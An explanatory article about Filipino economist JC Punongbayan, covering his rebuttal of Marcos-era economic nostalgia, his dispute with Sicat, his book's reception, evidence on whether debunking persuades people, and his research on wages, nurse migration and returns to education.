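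The choice of dates also matters a great deal. *Evaluating the economic costs of martial law in the Philippines* (2016), a student thesis at UPSE, used the same method for the Martial Law period itself and found the real Philippines ahead of its synthetic version by an average of $505 per person a year. It attributes the gap partly to heavy infrastructure spending and a push for export industries. Both results could be right, because borrowing and building raise output while the money lasts, and a study that stops before the debt crisis leaves out most of the losses that followed.

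*Were it not for Marcos, Filipinos today would have been richer*, the Martial Law Chronicles Project's early follow-up to the 2016 article, claimed that the average Filipino would be earning three to four times as much without Marcos's mismanagement. The 2026 estimate implies about twice as much output. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one is for incomes at a single date, while the newer one is an average that includes the first years of the crisis, before the gap had much time to grow. Still, the newer figure is based on a clearer method and is safer to quote.

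### The argument with Sicat

Punongbayan challenged the defenders' case directly in May 2023, after Sicat gave a lecture on his years in government. Punongbayan had won the Gerardo P. Sicat Award for his undergraduate thesis, but in *Correcting misleading claims by ex-President Marcos' technocrats* (2023) he still accused Sicat and former prime minister Cesar Virata of whitewashing the period.

Sicat had drawn a single trend line through decades of GDP and pointed out that output was above the line while he was in office and below it later. Punongbayan's best objection to the lecture is that the crash of 1984 and 1985 broke the series in two. One line through both parts will make the years before the crash look unusually good, whoever was in charge.

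He was less fair about the length of the setback. Sicat said that the "Ninoy shock" had set the country's growth back eight to ten years, and Punongbayan answered that the true figure was 21. But Sicat was estimating how much sooner the economy would have reached its later size without the shock, while Punongbayan counted the years until income per person returned to its 1982 level. Sicat did not explain how he had made his projections, which is a good reason to distrust them, but Punongbayan's figure doesn't disprove them.

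Sicat's 2011 paper is harder to dismiss than the lecture. He admits that Marcos mishandled the succession and failed to stop his wife Imelda's spending. But he argues that the constitution's limits on foreign ownership had left Philippine companies short of capital and dependent on loans. He also argues that earlier presidents had handed out land, mines and forests to their friends too. Punongbayan's evidence on debt is compatible with the first argument. The second is a weaker defense, since Sicat accepts that Marcos's long rule and absolute power may have made cronyism more obvious.

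They also disagree about the Bataan nuclear plant, which the Marcos government built and its successor refused to open. Sicat considers the refusal a national tragedy, because the country went on paying for a plant that produced no electricity and then ran short of power. Punongbayan points to problems in the plant's construction and to the commissions that went to Marcos and his associate Herminio Disini. The corruption is a serious charge against Marcos, but whether his successor should have run the finished plant depended on its safety and on the cost of the alternatives.

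### Reviews

The book ran out of stock within days, according to the College of Economics and Management at UP Los Baños. Solita Monsod, a UPSE professor emeritus and former planning secretary, called it "perhaps the most lethal weapon" against the golden age story. She was hardly neutral, since Punongbayan had been a teaching fellow in her course. De Dios was a discussant at the launch, according to Ateneo University Press' *[New from the Press] False Nostalgia* (2023). So was Marites Vitug, an editor at Rappler, who welcomed the book as an answer to people who think the young have no authority to write about the Marcos years.

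Abuso, a sociologist who had earlier studied how young Filipinos remember the regime, also reviewed the book for *Philippine Studies* in *JC Punongbayan's False Nostalgia* (2024). The historian Luis Zuriel Domingo reviewed it in *False Nostalgia* (2023) for *Social Science Diliman*, where Punongbayan is an associate editor. Domingo praised his use of sources and singled out the chapter on the exchange rate, where Punongbayan traces the peso back to the American colonial period before he deals with the myth. He found the economics and data overwhelming in places. He also doubted that a printed book could compete with social media, and thought that fact-checking had done little to stop disinformation in recent years.

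Punongbayan had anticipated some of this. He wrote at the launch that neither his book nor the others published around the same time could defeat the disinformation alone, and he called for better history teaching and lessons in checking facts online. His UPSE course on the economy of the 1970s and 1980s makes a small contribution to that.

### Does debunking change minds?

Punongbayan wrote that "study after study" had found that throwing data at people makes them cling to their beliefs even more, so he wrapped his statistics in stories. Recent evidence from Argentina suggests that data may work better than he thought. *Where the Grass Seems Greener* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 11,377 people during the country's 2023 presidential election.

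In the first, participants saw a chart of an imaginary country's economy and guessed how it would have done under a different kind of government. Some then read that, according to academic research, the economy would have done worse under populist or military rule. Among those who read about right-wing populism, expectations of its economic performance fell by 0.16 standard deviations and support for it by 0.15, both small shifts in the direction of the evidence.

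The second experiment is closer to the Marcos case. It dealt with Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile, which some people still remember as an economic miracle. Participants read information from academic articles, newspapers or social media saying that the economy had done well or badly under Pinochet. On average, this moved their beliefs by 0.06 standard deviations and their support for authoritarian rule by 0.03. Academic articles and newspapers changed beliefs, while social media barely did. This suggests that a book by a university economist could change readers' beliefs, but that the same facts might be less persuasive on TikTok.

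People who thought academic research disagreed with them, however, did not significantly change their minds when they read it. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a separate study of the same election, in which people's influence on their neighbors cancelled out the direct effects of fact-checking. The experiments also measured beliefs right after people read a short message the researchers gave them, whereas Punongbayan's readers have to choose to read a 377-page book.

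Part of the myth's appeal may also not depend on facts. *Populist desires, nostalgic narratives* (2024), a study of pro-Marcos videos on YouTube, found that the videos combine a romantic picture of the past with attacks on elites and on Marcos's critics. A viewer who sees economists as part of that elite has a reason to ignore their figures. In the Argentine experiments, people who read evidence against their existing views became less willing to receive more information.

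## What has he written about work, skills and artificial intelligence?

Punongbayan's research on work is mostly about education, especially how much a degree raises a graduate's pay. He has also written about wage laws and nurses who train in the Philippines and work abroad. The University of the Philippines School of Economics lists nothing on artificial intelligence among his selected works, and no column or interview of his on the subject could be opened.

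His interest in the subject goes back at least to 2011, when he co-wrote a discussion paper on why boys were falling behind girls in school. From September 2024 to January 2025 he was a labor market economist on an Asian Development Bank study of vocational training in Laos.

### Domestic workers and the minimum wage

His first Rappler article, published on 31 January 2013, was about the Kasambahay Law, which regulated the wages of domestic workers. President Aquino had just signed it. Punongbayan warned that some households would be unable to afford the legal wage and would let their helpers go. (His CV lists him as a Rappler contributor only from August 2013.)

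He later gave up much of this argument. In a column marking ten years of writing for Rappler, he admitted that he had applied basic microeconomics "rather naively". He wrote that the evidence that minimum wages destroy jobs had weakened since 2013, and that a higher minimum wage might even increase employment in some contexts.

The usual explanation for such an increase is that some employers face little competition for workers. The only hospital in a town may leave posts empty because it would have to give its existing staff the higher pay needed to fill them. If the law raises everyone's pay anyway, the hospital no longer saves money by leaving them empty. This reasoning fits a hospital better than a household with one helper, so the newer research doesn't show that his original warning was wrong.

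The law's record is also a poor test of what an enforced wage floor would do. Punongbayan reported that many helpers did not know their rights, many employers ignored the law, and labor officials lacked staff and could not easily get into private homes.

### Training nurses for jobs abroad

Punongbayan wrote that first article while working in government and finishing his master's thesis, as he recalled in Rappler's *How an economics columnist found his voice*. In the thesis, *Dynamic response of professional labor supply to global demand shocks*, he used Filipino nurses as the case.

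Nurses take years to train, so when foreign hospitals suddenly start hiring, only people who are already nurses can respond at once. Students who choose nursing because of the boom graduate about four years later, when the hiring may have stopped. The resulting surplus can discourage the next group of students and lead to another shortage. Economists call this a cobweb pattern. Researchers who looked only at the first year of a boom would miss most of the response, and those who looked only at the fifth might mistake a surplus of nurses for a lack of foreign demand.

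Foreign demand also makes it harder to estimate what a Filipino degree is worth. A nursing student may expect to earn a salary in London or Riyadh that a study of pay in the Philippines would leave out.

### What a degree pays

In *Returns to Education in the Philippines* (2024), Albert, Punongbayan and Muñoz examined how the earnings advantage of educated workers changed between 2005 and 2022. The Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), a government research institute, published it as a policy note. Punongbayan had already studied the subject in an unpublished 2013 paper using quantile regression, a technique he had also used in his undergraduate thesis.

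Economists usually estimate these returns with a wage equation. A simple version is

log(wage) = a + b × college + c × experience + …

The variable "college" is 1 for a graduate and 0 for a worker in the comparison group. The return is eᵇ − 1, so if b is 0.88, graduates earn about 141 percent more than comparable workers in the comparison group.

The return for college graduates fell from 141.4 percent in 2010 to 93.7 percent in 2022, according to Manila Bulletin's *PIDS study* (2024). The figures make more sense as wage premiums than as returns on investment, the newspaper's term, because a return on investment would also count tuition and the wages students give up. On that reading, for every P100 the comparison group earned, a graduate earned P241 in 2010 and P194 in 2022. The premium fell by a third, but graduates' relative pay fell by only a fifth, and they still earned nearly twice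 as much as the comparison group.

These figures look far larger than the ones that usually appear in policy debates. The congressional commission on education, EDCOM 2 (2023), put the gain at about 6 percent for each year of basic or vocational schooling and about 8 percent for each year of college. But yearly gains compound. For someone with ten years of school, the standard length before senior high school was added, and four years of college, the commission's rates give

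1.06¹⁰ × 1.08⁴ ≈ 2.44

That is 144 percent more than a worker with no schooling earns, close to the 2010 figure. If the policy note also used workers with no schooling as its comparison group, its figures imply an average gain of about 6.5 percent per year of education in 2010 and 4.8 percent in 2022.

The premium can shrink because graduates' pay fell or because less educated workers got a raise, which would be good news. Comparing what each group earned after inflation would show the difference. The premium also leaves out education's benefits to other people. EDCOM 2 mentioned lower crime, more innovation and greater civic participation, so a falling premium is a weak argument for spending less on education.

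### More equal or less?

The policy note's subtitle refers to "increased inequities". *Raising the Floor While Lowering the Ceiling* (2023), a separate study published a year earlier, compared 2005 with 2019 and reported similar trends, but its subtitle begins "Reduced Inequities". It found that the return to higher education, relative to workers who had not completed any grade, had fallen by 36 percentage points. The return fell by 69 points for low-wage graduates and stayed stable for high-wage graduates.

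The subtitles seem to contradict each other because they emphasize different gaps. "Reduction" refers to the gap in returns between levels of schooling, which narrowed. Among college graduates, however, the low-paid lost much more than the well-paid.

Suppose that, without college, a low-paid worker would earn P100 a day and a well-paid one P300, or 3 times as much. If college raises the low wage by 150 percent and the high wage by 100 percent, the two graduates earn P250 and P600, and the ratio falls to 2.4. If the low-wage return then drops by 69 percentage points, to 81 percent, while the high-wage return stays the same, the graduates earn P181 and P600. The ratio is now 3.3, so college widens the relative gap between the two workers instead of narrowing it.

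The figures in this example are invented, except for the 69-point drop, but Albert and colleagues reported the same kind of reversal. According to Daily Guardian's *Declining returns to education worsen economic inequality in PHL*, they found that low-wage workers gained more from a degree than high-wage workers in 2005 and that high-wage workers gained more by 2022, a change they called "alarming".

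This result is worrying, but it concerns graduates' pay, and we can infer little from it about their family backgrounds, since a well-paid graduate may have grown up poor. To show that college now does more for rich families' children, researchers would need to compare graduates by their parents' income. The idea is plausible, since EDCOM 2 reported that children from richer households tend to get better support at home.

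### Why the premium fell

PIDS (2024) gave possible reasons for the decline: growth in formal employment, the move from agriculture to services, changes in job quality and a decline in the quality of education. It also raised concerns about how well degree programs match industry needs.

The remedy depends on which of these matters most. Better teaching should raise graduates' pay if colleges are teaching less than they used to. It will help less if too few jobs need a degree, in which case the country needs more employers who can use skilled workers. Punongbayan's argument in his columns that foreign investment would create decent jobs is more relevant to this shortage of jobs.

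Some of the decline may also reflect a change in who goes to college. *Raising the Floor While Lowering the Ceiling* describes a marked rise in education participation over the period. When few people had degrees, graduates may have come more often from families whose children would have earned well anyway. As students from other families enroll, the average premium can fall even if each student gains as much from studying as before.

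Punongbayan has worried about the quality of schools for years. In a December 2019 column, he called the Philippines' 2018 results in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, a wake-up call. The country had come last in reading and second to last in mathematics and science. He later accused education officials of denial over a critical World Bank report. They had complained that the bank did not consult them, and the bank had taken the report off its website.

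Those test scores can't explain much of the fall in the college premium, though. A student who was 15 in 2018 was about 19 in 2022, usually too young to have finished college. The scores are better evidence about the graduates entering the job market now. Declining school quality could explain the earlier fall only if schools had been getting worse since well before 2018.

### Who gains from free tuition

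In March 2017, while lawmakers were considering free tuition at public colleges, Punongbayan argued in Rappler that it would not by itself make college more accessible. More college students came from the richest fifth of the population than from the poorest fifth, so much of the subsidy would go to families who could already pay. Critics on the left attacked the column as "neoliberal", and he stayed off Twitter for a few days. Duterte signed the free tuition law that August.

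His figures covered students who had enrolled while colleges still charged tuition, and free tuition could change who enrolls. But poor students still have to be admitted, pay for food and travel, and go without a full-time wage. Supporters of the law could reply that a benefit for everyone is easier to run, and harder for a later government to cut, than one that requires proof of poverty.

In the research on returns, the premium is falling for graduates who end up in low-paid work. Free tuition makes a degree cheaper but doesn't stop that fall. A student from a poor family may also find it harder to risk ending up in such work, even with no tuition to pay.

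In 2025, Punongbayan and Jefferson Arapoc completed a paper, based on a new survey, on a more targeted approach: affirmative action in Philippine colleges and universities. Punongbayan held a research fellowship from Ateneo de Manila University and EDCOM 2 at the time.

### Does the high school strand matter?

In 2016 Punongbayan wrote a policy note for the Asia Foundation on how to make senior high school work. His later study with Arapoc tested the program's requirement that students choose a strand before college.

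Punongbayan and Arapoc found no grade penalty in most programs. This may be because able students quickly learn what they missed. It could also be because most strands teach little that is specific to a degree, in which case students are making an early choice for little benefit. Either explanation is consistent with the penalty they found in science and engineering, because mathematics builds on earlier mathematics in a way that much of the humanities does not.

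UP admits some of the country's strongest students, who are probably better than most at catching up, so the penalty could be larger at less selective universities.

The study also measures grades rather than earnings. A student who switches from the business strand to a psychology degree and does well has overcome the mismatch between strand and degree, but may still face the other mismatch that worries PIDS, between the degree and the available jobs. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same students into work and compare their pay.
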